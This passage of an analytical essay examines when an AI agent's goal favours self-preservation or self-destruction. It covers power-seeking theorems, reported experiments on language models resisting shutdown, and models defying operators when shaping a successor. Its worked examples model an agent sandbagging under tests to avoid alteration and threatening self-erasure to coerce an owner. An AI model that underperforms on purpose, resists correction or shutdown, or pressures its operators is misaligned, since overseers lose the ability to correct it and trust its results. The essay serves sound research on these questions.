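No organism needed to know that it was being tested, or why. Mutations appeared at random, and the system deleted most of the fast copiers, leaving those whose programs happened to do little under test conditions. Selection produced a population that looked as if it were planning ahead. This is not sandbagging as defined here, which has to be deliberate, but it involves the same trade-off as the worker's choice. The Road Runner agents also needed only trial and error to learn to die before a harder level.

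The difference affects how to prevent the behaviour. A credible promise to leave the quota alone gives a worker a reason to speed up the next day, but it would have no effect on Ofria's organisms, which changed only as different ones survived.

Researchers have observed language models deliberately underperforming when told that good results would bring unwanted consequences.

### Holding back, accepting alteration or ending

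Roy's workers faced lower pay for performing well, and Ofria's fast copiers faced deletion. An agent may also expect its operators to change its goal if it performs well, in which case destroying itself becomes an option to compare with underperforming.

A constructed example puts the options on one scale. An agent expects its operators to alter it so that it works against its present goal. By that goal, the alteration is worth −5. Ending itself is worth 0. Holding back is worth 4 if nobody notices, because the operators then leave the agent as it is. If they do notice, the alteration goes ahead. With q as the probability that they notice, holding back is worth

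4(1 − q) − 5q = 4 − 9q

This is greater than 0 when q is below four ninths, or about 44%. Above that, the agent does better to end itself:

| Probability of being noticed | Holding back | Accepting alteration | Ending itself | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | −5 | 0 | holding back |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −5 | 0 | holding back |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −5 | 0 | ending itself |
| 0.9 | −4.1 | −5 | 0 | ending itself |

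If the agent has no way to end itself, it will hold back even at q = 0.9, since the worst that can follow is the alteration it expected anyway. But if holding back also sets the goal back by 1 in lost work, whether or not anyone notices, it is worth 3 − 9q. An agent that can end itself will then do so when q is above one third. Without that option, it will accept the alteration when q is above eight ninths.

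Repeated tests give the agent more reason to end itself. If each test has an independent 10% chance of exposing it, its total chance of exposure is 41% over five tests and 47% over six. The agent would hold back if it expected five tests but end itself if it expected six.

How bad the alteration is matters as much as the chance of being noticed. If the alteration is worth A and the other values stay the same, ending is best when q is greater than 4/(4 − A), provided A is negative:

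| Value of the alteration, A | Ending is best when q exceeds |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.80 |
| −5 | 0.44 |
| −20 | 0.17 |
| 0 or more | never |

An altered agent that merely ignored the old goal would be worth 0 by that goal, the same as no agent. Holding back would then be the better choice at any q below 1. Ending itself is the best plan only if the agent expects the alteration to make it work against its current goal. If the alteration were worth more than 4, the agent would accept it and perform at full strength.

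The example also assumes that the agent cannot end itself once the operators notice it holding back. If it could always end itself before they altered it, it could hold back and end itself only if noticed. That plan is worth 4(1 − q), which is greater than 0 unless discovery is certain, so ending itself immediately would never be the better choice. If the agent had a 50% chance of being able to end itself after being noticed, the threshold would rise from 44% to about 62%.

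Setting the value of ending at 0 assumes that the agent's absence neither helps nor harms its goal. A successor that pursued the same goal would raise that value and lower the threshold.

The figure of −5 depends on the agent judging life after the alteration by its current goal, even though the altered agent would have a different goal and might do very well by it. An agent that cares only about the total reward it will receive, whatever the reward is for, would value the alteration at 8 if its altered version could expect a reward of 8, and would perform as well as it could to bring the alteration about. An agent whose objective counts only what it achieves while its current goal is intact would value both alteration and ending at 0, and would hold back at any q below 1.

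## Do most goals give an agent a reason to stay in existence?

Most goals give an agent a reason to stay in existence if surviving lets it choose among several outcomes and its objective doesn't score ceasing to exist above nearly all of them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that we should expect an intelligent agent to want to survive even if we know nothing about its final goals. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, they also expect it to want to keep its desires as they are, improve itself and acquire resources. They regard each of these as a convergent instrumental goal, a means that serves a wide range of final goals.

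### What the argument claims

Bostrom calls a means convergent if having it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means. His definition allows for exceptions, and Gallow gives the obvious one of an agent that wants only to kill itself and has the opportunity.

Stuart Russell's remark that a dead machine can't fetch the coffee has similar limits. If a machine's only goal is to fetch one cup, it has a reason to survive until the cup is on the table, but not afterwards. It would always have a reason to survive if its goal were to fetch a cup every morning.

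Gallow also objects to Bostrom's inference from what would help an agent to what it will pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with many ends, but the money isn't worth the time it would take to get. Likewise, surviving may require an agent to give up more than it would gain. Suppose another year of operation is worth 10 to an agent, and a backup power supply would raise its chance of lasting the year from 90% to 95%. The backup is worth 0.5, so the agent won't install it if that means giving up something worth more than 0.5, even though surviving would help it.

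### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) define "a wide range of goals" precisely in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start with an environment that has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, but no rewards. They then take any reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and consider every way of rearranging those numbers among the states. Action *a* tends to be optimal over action *b* if, for every reward function, at least as many arrangements favour *a* as favour *b*. Equal counts satisfy this definition, so "most" can mean half.

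*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives an example in which an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms that it can't leave. Being shut down is worth 3 per step, each place to stay in the left-hand room is worth 2, and each place to stay in the right-hand room is worth 1, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would make the agent go right, and swapping it with one of the 2s would make it go left.

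The proof relies on such swaps. Shutdown is a dead end, where the agent receives the same reward for ever. If an arrangement of rewards makes the dead end best, swapping its reward with that of a state where the agent could stay alive makes the arrangement favour survival. Several such states allow several swaps. Suppose the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the agent can settle in the dead end or in any of three other states. The dead end has the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 possible arrangements.

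Turner and colleagues use the same idea to define power. A state's power is roughly the reward per step that an agent could obtain from that state onward, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward it finds there. If the agent can settle in either of two places, the state's power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. With a hundred places to choose from, it is about 0.99.

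They illustrate the result with *Pac-Man*, keeping the game's rules but ignoring its score. In one position, moving left kills the player at once, while other moves leave thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. If the player could settle in 1,000 other states, and every state has a different reward, immediate death has the highest reward in one out of every 1,001 ways of assigning those rewards to the states.

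However, the paper treats the end of the game as a screen showing the final position, so dying somewhere else is a different lasting outcome. The theorem shows that the player tends to avoid this particular death, but some of the reward functions that make him avoid it will lead him to die elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to any single state in which an agent can stay. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot tends not to idle forever at one spot in a room, because there are so many others. The robot can still pass through that spot on its way elsewhere, but it tends to avoid shutdown altogether because it can't leave that state.

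This result assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited run, so rewards on the way to a lasting outcome don't affect the average. With heavy discounting, those early rewards can determine which plan is best, as in the earlier example where an agent died rather than go through three bad steps to reach endless good ones.

Turner and colleagues prove that if an action strictly increases power when the agent doesn't discount future rewards, it also does so when the agent discounts them slightly. They leave open whether results about which action is optimal also carry over to slight discounting. Another theorem holds at every discount factor, but only if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, including any delays. All of the paper's theorems assume that the agent can observe its state and acts optimally.

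### Where death falls on the scale

How an objective scores death can matter more than how many alternatives the agent has. Suppose an agent can die or settle permanently in state A, B or C, and cares only about its average reward. If we draw all four rewards independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest, so death is best a quarter of the time.

Death usually has a reward of 0. If we keep it at 0 and draw the rewards for A, B and C independently and evenly from −1 to 1, death is best only when all three are negative. Each is negative half the time, so this happens in one case in eight. If all three rewards are always negative, death is always best.

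More generally, if death has a reward of d between −1 and 1, it is best with probability ((1 + d)/2)³:

| Reward for death | Cases in which death is best |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0% |
| −0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 1 | 100% |

Subtracting 0.5 from the other three rewards has the same effect as raising death's reward from 0 to 0.5, which is the reward shift described earlier. Adding more ways to live makes death less likely to be the best option only if some of them might be better than death. With ten ways to live instead of three, death is best in about 0.1% of cases if its reward is 0, in about 6% if its reward is 0.5, and still in every case if its reward is 1.

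Death is also more likely to be the best option if the rewards of the alternatives rise and fall together. For example, a penalty for operating might lower the value of every state in which the agent is alive. In the extreme case where A, B and C always have the same reward, death, with a reward of 0, is best half the time, however many such states there are.

None of this contradicts the theorem. If death has a reward of 0 and the other states have −1, −2 and −3, the agent dies. The theorem concerns all 24 ways of assigning those rewards to the states, and the agent avoids death in 18 of them. But death has a negative reward in all 18, so a designer whose software always sets death to 0 will never produce one of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they weight every arrangement equally, although some may be more likely in practice. They also note that designers usually try to specify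 a good reward function.

The count also depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives an example that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the four-outcome example, if we replaced death with a hundred such states and drew every reward in the same way, one of those states would be best in 97% of cases.

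A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but thinks it means giving up the method of counting arrangements. The defender then needs a reason to expect the agent to care about differences between the ways it could live. Ordinary tasks often provide such a reason. A coffee machine's goal distinguishes between a full cup and an empty one, but not between two ways of being switched off that leave the same cup on the table.

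### Random desires

Gallow asks what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires. In this model, how much the agent likes each possible world has the same average, is as likely to fall a given amount above that average as below it, and is independent of how much it likes the other worlds. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options, so if it must choose between one way of surviving and one way of ending, it is as likely to end as to survive.

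This is compatible with the one in four above, because death scores higher than each of A, B and C half the time but higher than all three only a quarter of the time. Gallow proves that an agent with n options chooses any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four. Keeping death at 0 in the four-outcome example gives this minimum. The table's lower figures come from scoring death below the average of the alternatives, which Gallow's assumptions rule out.

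Gallow does find some biases. If the agent's desires follow a normal distribution, it is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with unpredictable results could lead to worlds the agent likes or worlds it dislikes, so its expected value tends to be near the middle. A predictable option is more likely to be either the best or the worst.

This bias can favour death. Suppose death has one certain outcome, while each of three ways of surviving has four equally likely outcomes. If the value the agent places on each outcome is drawn from the same normal distribution, death is best in about 35% of cases, compared with 25% if all four options were alike. If each way of surviving has one certain outcome and death has four equally likely ones, the figure falls to about 17%. Gallow suggests that a novel and disruptive agent may leave more to chance by surviving than by dying.

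An agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. Keeping them lets it pick the better of two outcomes instead of being limited to one, so it does better to keep them in two cases out of three if the values of the three outcomes are drawn at random from the same distribution. This gives the agent a reason to resist a shutdown that its operators intend to use to change its desires. But an agent that can't prevent the change may prefer to destroy itself, as in the previous section's comparison of being altered with ceasing to exist.

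Finally, the agent tends to choose options that lead to more choices later. This resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow argues that it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives a round, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. If it plans to play three rounds, it has a 42% chance of dying.

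The example works because playing leads to further choices and the safe option doesn't. If the safe option leaves open as many later choices as the dangerous one, death only takes choices away, so Gallow's bias and Turner and colleagues' theorem both favour survival. Gallow agrees that the result depends on the agent's situation.

Much also depends on what an agent can care about. Gallow's agent can care about any difference between two options, including which act it performs. It might want to calculate digits of π and dislike any interruption, even one that would help it calculate more later. Turner and colleagues instead attach rewards to states, which an agent may be able to reach in several ways.

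Suppose an agent can guarantee outcome a by destroying itself, or survive and choose between a and b, with no drawback to surviving. If it cares only about which outcome occurs, surviving is better when it prefers b and equally good otherwise. If it also cares whether it is still running, it may prefer destroying itself and getting a to surviving with either outcome. The argument for survival is therefore stronger for agents with goals like fetching coffee than for agents whose desires could be about anything, including their own existence.

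Tarsney (2025) also finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* But the claim may have limited predictive use, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. Tarsney finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

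### Agents with several goals

Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that survival can help an agent achieve one of its goals without being best for all its goals together. The agent may also care about human wellbeing or about doing what people ask. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* compares this to robbing a bank. The money would help a person achieve many goals, but that person may also value fairness, the welfare of others and the rule of law.

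Suppose an agent gains 1 for each day of work and loses 5 if it resists a shutdown that its operators want. The reward for work always gives it some reason to resist. If resisting would give it only three more days, the agent does better by shutting down, since the extra work is worth at most 3. If it could work for ever, the extra work would be worth 10 at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and it would resist. To prevent this, a single penalty must exceed everything the agent could gain after resisting, as with the failure penalties discussed earlier.

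Alternatively, the agent might lose 1.5 for each day it runs against its operators' wishes. Resisting shutdown would then leave it worse off, however long it expected to run. A goal that competes with survival has to keep counting against survival over time, and we can't learn whether it will from an argument that survival is useful.

Thorstad mainly questions whether these arguments show that an agent about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down. He doesn't expect opponents to dispute that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations. On his objection, survival is still one consideration among several, so predicting what an agent will do requires knowing its other goals and how much each one counts.

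### From most rewards to one agent

An agent acts on the reward function it has, and rearranged versions of that function don't affect what it does. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* illustrates this with a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. The person values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If the values were swapped, the person would rob her, and if blackmail and murder were added as options, many more arrangements of the values would favour a crime. None of this makes the person more likely to commit one, because their values came from upbringing and moral learning rather than random assignment.

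An agent that values shutdown most may likewise have learned to do so for good reasons. The theorem doesn't model how training produces goals, so we can't use it to predict that the agent could easily have valued survival instead.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to show that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in some new situations. As Thorstad describes their work, they assume that the agent learns some reward function that produces the best behaviour in every state it visited during training, and that all such functions are equally likely. Training therefore doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited. Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or move to other unvisited states to which it can keep returning. If it discounts future rewards only slightly, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of one of those states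 turns a function that favours shutdown into an equally likely one that doesn't. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to shut down.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't need to be taught separately not to steal an albino snake, and leading AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases. He accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, and that adding more might improve safety. The disagreement is therefore about how well agents generalise to situations involving their own shutdown, and this has to be tested by experiment.

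Another common objection is that real agents are rarely optimal, but agents don't have to be perfect optimisers to tend to seek power. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theorems to a wide range of decision procedures that he calls retargetable, meaning roughly that changing their parameters can direct them to different outcomes. He finds that as more power is at stake, a larger share of parameter settings leads to seeking it. But knowing what share of parameter settings or reward functions leads to power-seeking isn't enough to predict which one training will select.

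### How language models respond to shutdown requests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen language models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would cause a shutdown. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time and went on to answer further problems.

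The models had a task to finish and no instruction to allow the shutdown. Adding that instruction lowered the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task. When they said that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2%.

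Thorstad reports that Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by also explaining how to shut down. Resistance also disappeared when they explained that the system would be wiped and replaced with a more capable one. If the models had been trying to survive, this news should have given them more reason to resist. Conflicting or unclear instructions better explain these models' original behaviour.

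*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested seven newer models in more varied circumstances. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and observed how each model continued. The recordings came from two sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The models could check whether a request came from an authorised operator. The researchers ran 63,000 tests and counted a model as non-compliant if it postponed or refused the shutdown or kept working.

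Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the models had no way to check who had sent the request. The table gives the percentage of non-compliant responses:

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check |
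|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

Every model had an unfinished task that shutdown would interrupt, as in Russell's coffee example. When given a way to verify the shutdown request, most of them nearly always stopped anyway. This fits Thorstad's point that an agent's other goals can outweigh the usefulness of staying on. But the tests gave the models only ordinary tasks as goals, and no chance to prevent a request from being sent. A model with a goal of its own that shutdown would defeat might behave differently.

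A model that ignores an unverified shutdown request may also be guarding against a fake one. The researchers planted false shutdown requests in files and other data that the models read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen 3.8 27B for none. These stops aren't evidence that a model prefers to be shut down, since it may have followed an instruction it took to be genuine.

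In 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model verified that the shutdown request was genuine and still didn't stop, so the need to authenticate requests doesn't explain all the resistance. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a request but postponed the shutdown because its finished work was "unsubmitted".

Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons given in non-compliant responses. On Terminal-Bench, 39% called the request suspicious and 22% put the task first. On SWE-chat, 26% put the task first, and another 8% said the work was nearly finished. We would expect these reasons from an agent that stays on only to finish its task. However, 52% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason, and the stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour.

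## When does an ordinary goal go better without the agent that pursues it?

A goal such as delivering a parcel or making paperclips goes better without the agent when what the agent leaves behind would achieve more than the agent could by staying. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) emphasises that a destroyed agent makes no further progress. But other machines and people may continue to make progress, and the agent's destruction can sometimes help them.

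For such a goal, comparing the termination value with the continuation value means comparing two probabilities:

P(goal met, if the agent stays and acts as well as it can)

P(goal met, if the agent ends itself and leaves its resources behind)

An agent does better to end itself if its goal is more likely to be met that way than if it continues to exist. For a goal that can be met to different degrees, such as making many paperclips, the comparison is between expected amounts instead of probabilities.

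Suppose two robots are carrying medicine to a mountain hut, and one delivery is enough. The first has a 50% chance of arriving and the second 60%, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80%. If the first robot hands over its battery, which shuts it down for good, the second has a 90% chance of arriving. The first robot should therefore give up its battery. If its own chance of arriving were above 75%, it should keep the battery.

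Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) that applies the same comparison to a shutdown button. Under certain assumptions about its preferences, an agent will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed.

### The paperclip maximiser's last step

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine whose only goal is as many paperclips as possible. Its body contains metal, so it might eventually turn itself into paperclips.

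A paperclip-making machine has no reason to turn itself into clips early. A one-tonne machine contains enough metal for a million one-gram clips, far fewer than it could make from a planet's ore. Its own metal matters only once it has used up everything else within reach.

Even then, the machine can take most of itself apart and keep running. Suppose it keeps a 10-kilogram core that can still think and bend wire, and turns the rest into 990,000 clips. Converting the core would add 10,000 more. But a comet with metal for 200 million clips may pass once, and by then the core will be too rusted to make into clips, though still able to catch the comet. Waiting is the better plan if the chance of the comet coming is above 1 in 20,000, and if the chance is lower, the machine does best by converting the core and so destroying itself.

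A machine also can't bend its last working part into a clip, so it has to leave behind a simple press to finish the job, and the press remains as scrap. If the clips need protection from rust or thieves, the machine may do better to keep a guard running, and it could be that guard itself.

### Successors that would do better

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals, where the weaker one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger can take control. But two machines with the same goal can usually achieve more together than either can alone, so the weaker one should destroy itself only if it takes up something the stronger could use better, such as scarce computer hardware.

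Suppose a computer can run only one program. The current program makes 100 clips a day and a new one would make 150. If the new program might have a different goal and make no clips, the current program should hand over only if it is more than two thirds sure that they share a goal. If a successor with a different goal would also melt down 100 existing clips a day, the current program needs to be more than 80% sure. Keeping an archived copy to restore if the successor misbehaves would lower that threshold, so archiving is often better than deletion.

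*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an agent would often lack this confidence. A more capable system threatens the agent that builds it for the same reasons it threatens people, and copying the objective may not help. If the objective gives each machine credit only for clips it makes itself, a successor with an exact copy of it becomes a stronger competitor for the same steel. To avoid this, the two would have to optimise one shared objective, so that neither could succeed without the other. Salib expects AIs of roughly human ability to put off improving themselves until they know how to align the result.

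*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that an agent may not fully understand its own goals. If it can't write down exactly what it wants, it will struggle to build a successor that wants the same thing. *Embedded Agency* finds no deep difference between this problem and keeping one's own goals stable over time, so an agent that stays and keeps learning faces it too.

In a toy simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent that makes cars can take an action that changes its reward function without reducing the number of cars made at that step. It avoids the action whenever the new function would lead to choices that score lower on the old one. When the new choices would score equally well, the agent is sometimes indifferent. The agent therefore loses nothing by being replaced with a successor that does the same work, but it has a reason to prefer replacement only if the successor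 would do better.

### When running the agent costs too much

An agent's own resource use can count against its goal. Suppose an agent has to minimise a building's electricity use. It has cut consumption from 100 units a day to 80, but its computer uses another 5. If it sets the heating and lights on timers and shuts down, total consumption settles at 81. Shutting down saves 4 units a day, so it is the better plan unless the agent expects to find larger savings by continuing to run.

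An agent's presence can harm its goal in other ways. A robot that counts nesting birds may frighten them off the nest, and a robot that cleans a laboratory may shed dust. *Basic AI drives* mentions more extreme goals, such as using as few resources as possible or being as unintelligent as possible.

If the agent can pause, none of this requires it to destroy itself. The electricity agent could wake for a minute each month to check the timers, which would use almost no electricity and catch a fault before it wasted much. Deleting itself is better only if storing it uses a lot of electricity, or if someone might restart it for another purpose.

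Some animals shed a part of themselves once they have less need for it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself. It then needs less information processing and digests part of its own brain. Bostrom uses this to show that intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses. The sea squirt itself survives, because it still has to feed and reproduce.

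### Threats and promises

An agent that is visibly ready to destroy itself can get something it wants from others. In Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), a man knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because the householder is more likely to believe him.

Suppose a factory's agent makes 100 clips a day and wants enough extra steel to make 150. It threatens to erase itself unless the owner supplies the steel. Losing the agent would cost the owner 80 and the steel costs 30, so the owner should give in if the chance of the agent carrying out the threat is above three eighths. But once the owner has refused, erasing itself would reduce the agent's output from 100 to 0, so the agent wouldn't carry out the threat. An owner who understands this will ignore it.

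The agent can make its threat credible by installing a device that erases it automatically if the steel doesn't arrive, and letting the owner inspect the device. This is worthwhile if the agent is more than two thirds sure that the owner will give in, because it is risking 100 clips a day for a chance of 150. If the owner refuses anyway, the agent's destruction doesn't help its goal, but it was still a possible result of the best plan.

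Schelling explains the general method with a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The commitment has to be visible and hard to undo. The seller could spoil it by paying the third party to release the buyer. If both sides commit to incompatible prices before hearing from each other, there is no sale.

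A threat of self-destruction can work even if carrying it out would hurt the agent most. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, disproves the common argument that a credible threat has to hurt the opponent more than the one who carries it out. The threat's success depends on whether the opponent would rather give in than suffer its own loss.

A promise works differently, because the agent destroys itself if the deal succeeds. Suppose a company will let an agent run its plant for a month only if the agent is certain to delete itself afterwards. The agent would make 500 clips in that month, but only 200 over its whole life in a small workshop without the deal, so it should accept. After the month, though, it could make another 50 clips by staying, so the company has no reason to believe the promise unless the agent builds in a deletion timer that it can't stop.

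Bostrom describes a milder solution, in which an agent makes keeping its commitments a final goal and lets others verify this. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also lists such situations, where other agents respond to an agent's goals, among the main exceptions to convergent instrumental goals. An agent that can make trustworthy promises this way doesn't need a self-destruct device, though it will still delete itself if it promised to.

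### Finished tasks

An agent that has finished its task no longer has a reason to survive, but it doesn't necessarily have a reason to destroy itself. A machine that has fetched its one cup of coffee is indifferent between staying on and switching off, so any other consideration can decide which it does. If its goal also includes saving electricity, it should switch itself off. It should do the same if someone would otherwise have to spend a minute switching it off and it values that person's time.

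In practice, the agent is rarely certain that it has finished. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check does less for the goal than the last, but the agent will keep checking as long as nothing else has a higher expected value. Salib mentions a similar agent that has to remove the dust from one room and might use a large share of the world's resources to keep rechecking the room.

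Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake, and each check finds and corrects half of the mistakes that remain. The first check adds 0.5 in a million to the probability of success, the second 0.25 in a million, and so on. All the checks together add less than one in a million, but if checking has no penalty, each one is still better than stopping. If each check instead has a penalty equal to a one-in-a-billion loss in the probability of success, the agent makes nine checks and stops, because the tenth would add slightly less than the penalty.

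A tiny probability can also count against staying. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a mistake but a two-in-a-million chance of breaking a good clip, it should leave at once. So the agent has reason to stay only if it is more likely to repair its finished work than to damage it.

### Which copy counts as the agent?

Copies complicate the question because an agent can delete one running program and leave others like it at work. Bostrom points out that an artificial agent may place no final value on its own survival. A software agent that can switch bodies or make exact duplicates also needn't care much about preserving any one program or machine. He suggests that we might identify such agents by their final goals, as "teleological threads", so an agent would survive as long as something still pursues its goal.

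For a goal that doesn't mention the agent, the test gives an answer without settling which copy is "itself". It compares the outcome with a given copy and without it. Suppose each copy has an independent 90% chance of completing a task, and one success is enough:

| Copies running | Chance of success | Added by the last copy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90 |
| 2 | 99% | 9 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
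| 4 | 99.99% | 0.09 |

If running each copy harms the goal as much as losing half a percentage point in the chance of success, three copies should run and a fourth should delete itself. Real copies would probably share the same faults and fail together, so extra copies would help less than the table shows.

The four copies may still disagree about which should go. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) accepts that losing one copy matters less when there are many, but expects each to try to preserve itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. If each copy is 99% sure of itself and 95% sure of the others, it will want another copy to go. This reason is weaker if the copies can inspect each other's programs and check that they all have the same goal.

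An agent's copies may not keep its goal. Venkat Arun argues that without a central authority, copies of a paperclip maximiser would come under natural selection. Those that put slightly more effort into copying themselves and slightly less into making paperclips would spread. So unless something keeps the copies to the original goal, an agent that deletes itself and relies on them is also relying on their distant descendants to pursue that goal.

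An experiment in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) suggests that an agent's idea of what it is can affect how it treats a successor. Researchers trained models to think of themselves as their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), a single running instance, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. A successor can carry on the last three. When models trained on one of those three identities could influence how their successor was built, they often went against their operator's instruction and made it their own continuation. They did so in 48% of responses for family, 44% for goal and 43% for preferences.

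These models weren't more willing to give up control when they identified with something that could outlast them. They could also choose to keep authority over their successor after being retired. The original model never chose this, but models that identified with their preferences did in 17% of responses, compared with 4% for those that identified with their weights or instance. The researchers trained the models to see themselves in these ways, so the results don't show how a model would see itself without that training. The models also never had to decide whether to end themselves for the sake of a goal.

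### Cells that die for their relatives

Biology provides the best-documented cases of self-destruction that benefits something else. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies, and a gene can do this by killing the organism that carries it if enough relatives with the same gene benefit. *The Meaning of Death* gives the condition, known as Hamilton's rule:

r · b > c

Here c is how much of its own reproduction the organism gives up, b is how much its relatives gain, and r is their relatedness, which measures how genetically similar two individuals are compared with the group average. In a group descended from a single cell, r is 1, so natural selection favours a cell's death whenever the others gain more than it loses.

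Bacteria infected by a phage, a type of virus, often have little to lose by dying. Suppose an infected cell has a 2% chance of surviving if it does nothing, so c is 0.02 of a normal cell's future reproduction. If dying before the phage multiplies saves half a neighbour on average, b is 0.5, and self-destruction passes the test for any r above 0.04. For a healthy cell c is 1, so its death would have to save more than one identical neighbour.

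*Prophages encode phage-defense systems with cognate self-immunity* tested a defence protein called BstA in *Salmonella*. The researchers infected bacteria with and without working BstA, using enough phage to reach most of the cells. Under the microscope, all the cells burst within three hours either way. In liquid culture, the phage multiplied more than a hundredfold in bacteria without BstA but did not multiply in bacteria with it. In both cases, 1% to 2% of the bacteria survived.

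BstA did not help the infected cell, but it stopped the phage from spreading to others. The researchers suggested that the protein protects the population by sacrificing infected cells, though the sacrifice was small because infected cells without the protein died just as often.

When an infected bacterium kills itself, the benefit depends on how many of its neighbours are still healthy. *Structure-functional characterization of Lactococcus AbiA phage defense system* explains that this defence works when phages are scarce and only a minority of cells are infected. When most cells are infected, they die from either the phage or the defence, and few remain to benefit. The researchers tested two defence proteins, AbiA and AbiK, at 0.1, 1 and 10 phages per cell and found no sign that either worked by killing infected cells, so the fact that a protein protects bacteria from phages isn't enough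 to show self-sacrifice.

Bacterial colonies under attack from rivals show a similar pattern. *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare* describes how nearly all the cells along one edge of a colony burst when toxins called colicins spread in from that side. Genetically identical cells behind them could benefit. The paper links this behaviour to cells that had already lost their ability to reproduce, and so would lose little by dying. The bursting still slowed the colony's expansion into new territory.

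*Suicidal selection* used digital organisms to test whether benefits to relatives are enough for self-destruction to evolve. A mutation could give an organism an instruction that had a 5% chance of killing it each time it ran. In one set of trials, a death caused by the instruction multiplied the metabolic rate of the organism's relatives by five. In the controls, it had no effect on them. The researchers removed other possible advantages of dying and found that programmed death could evolve through benefits to relatives alone. As in Ofria's experiment, this did not require any organism to predict anything.

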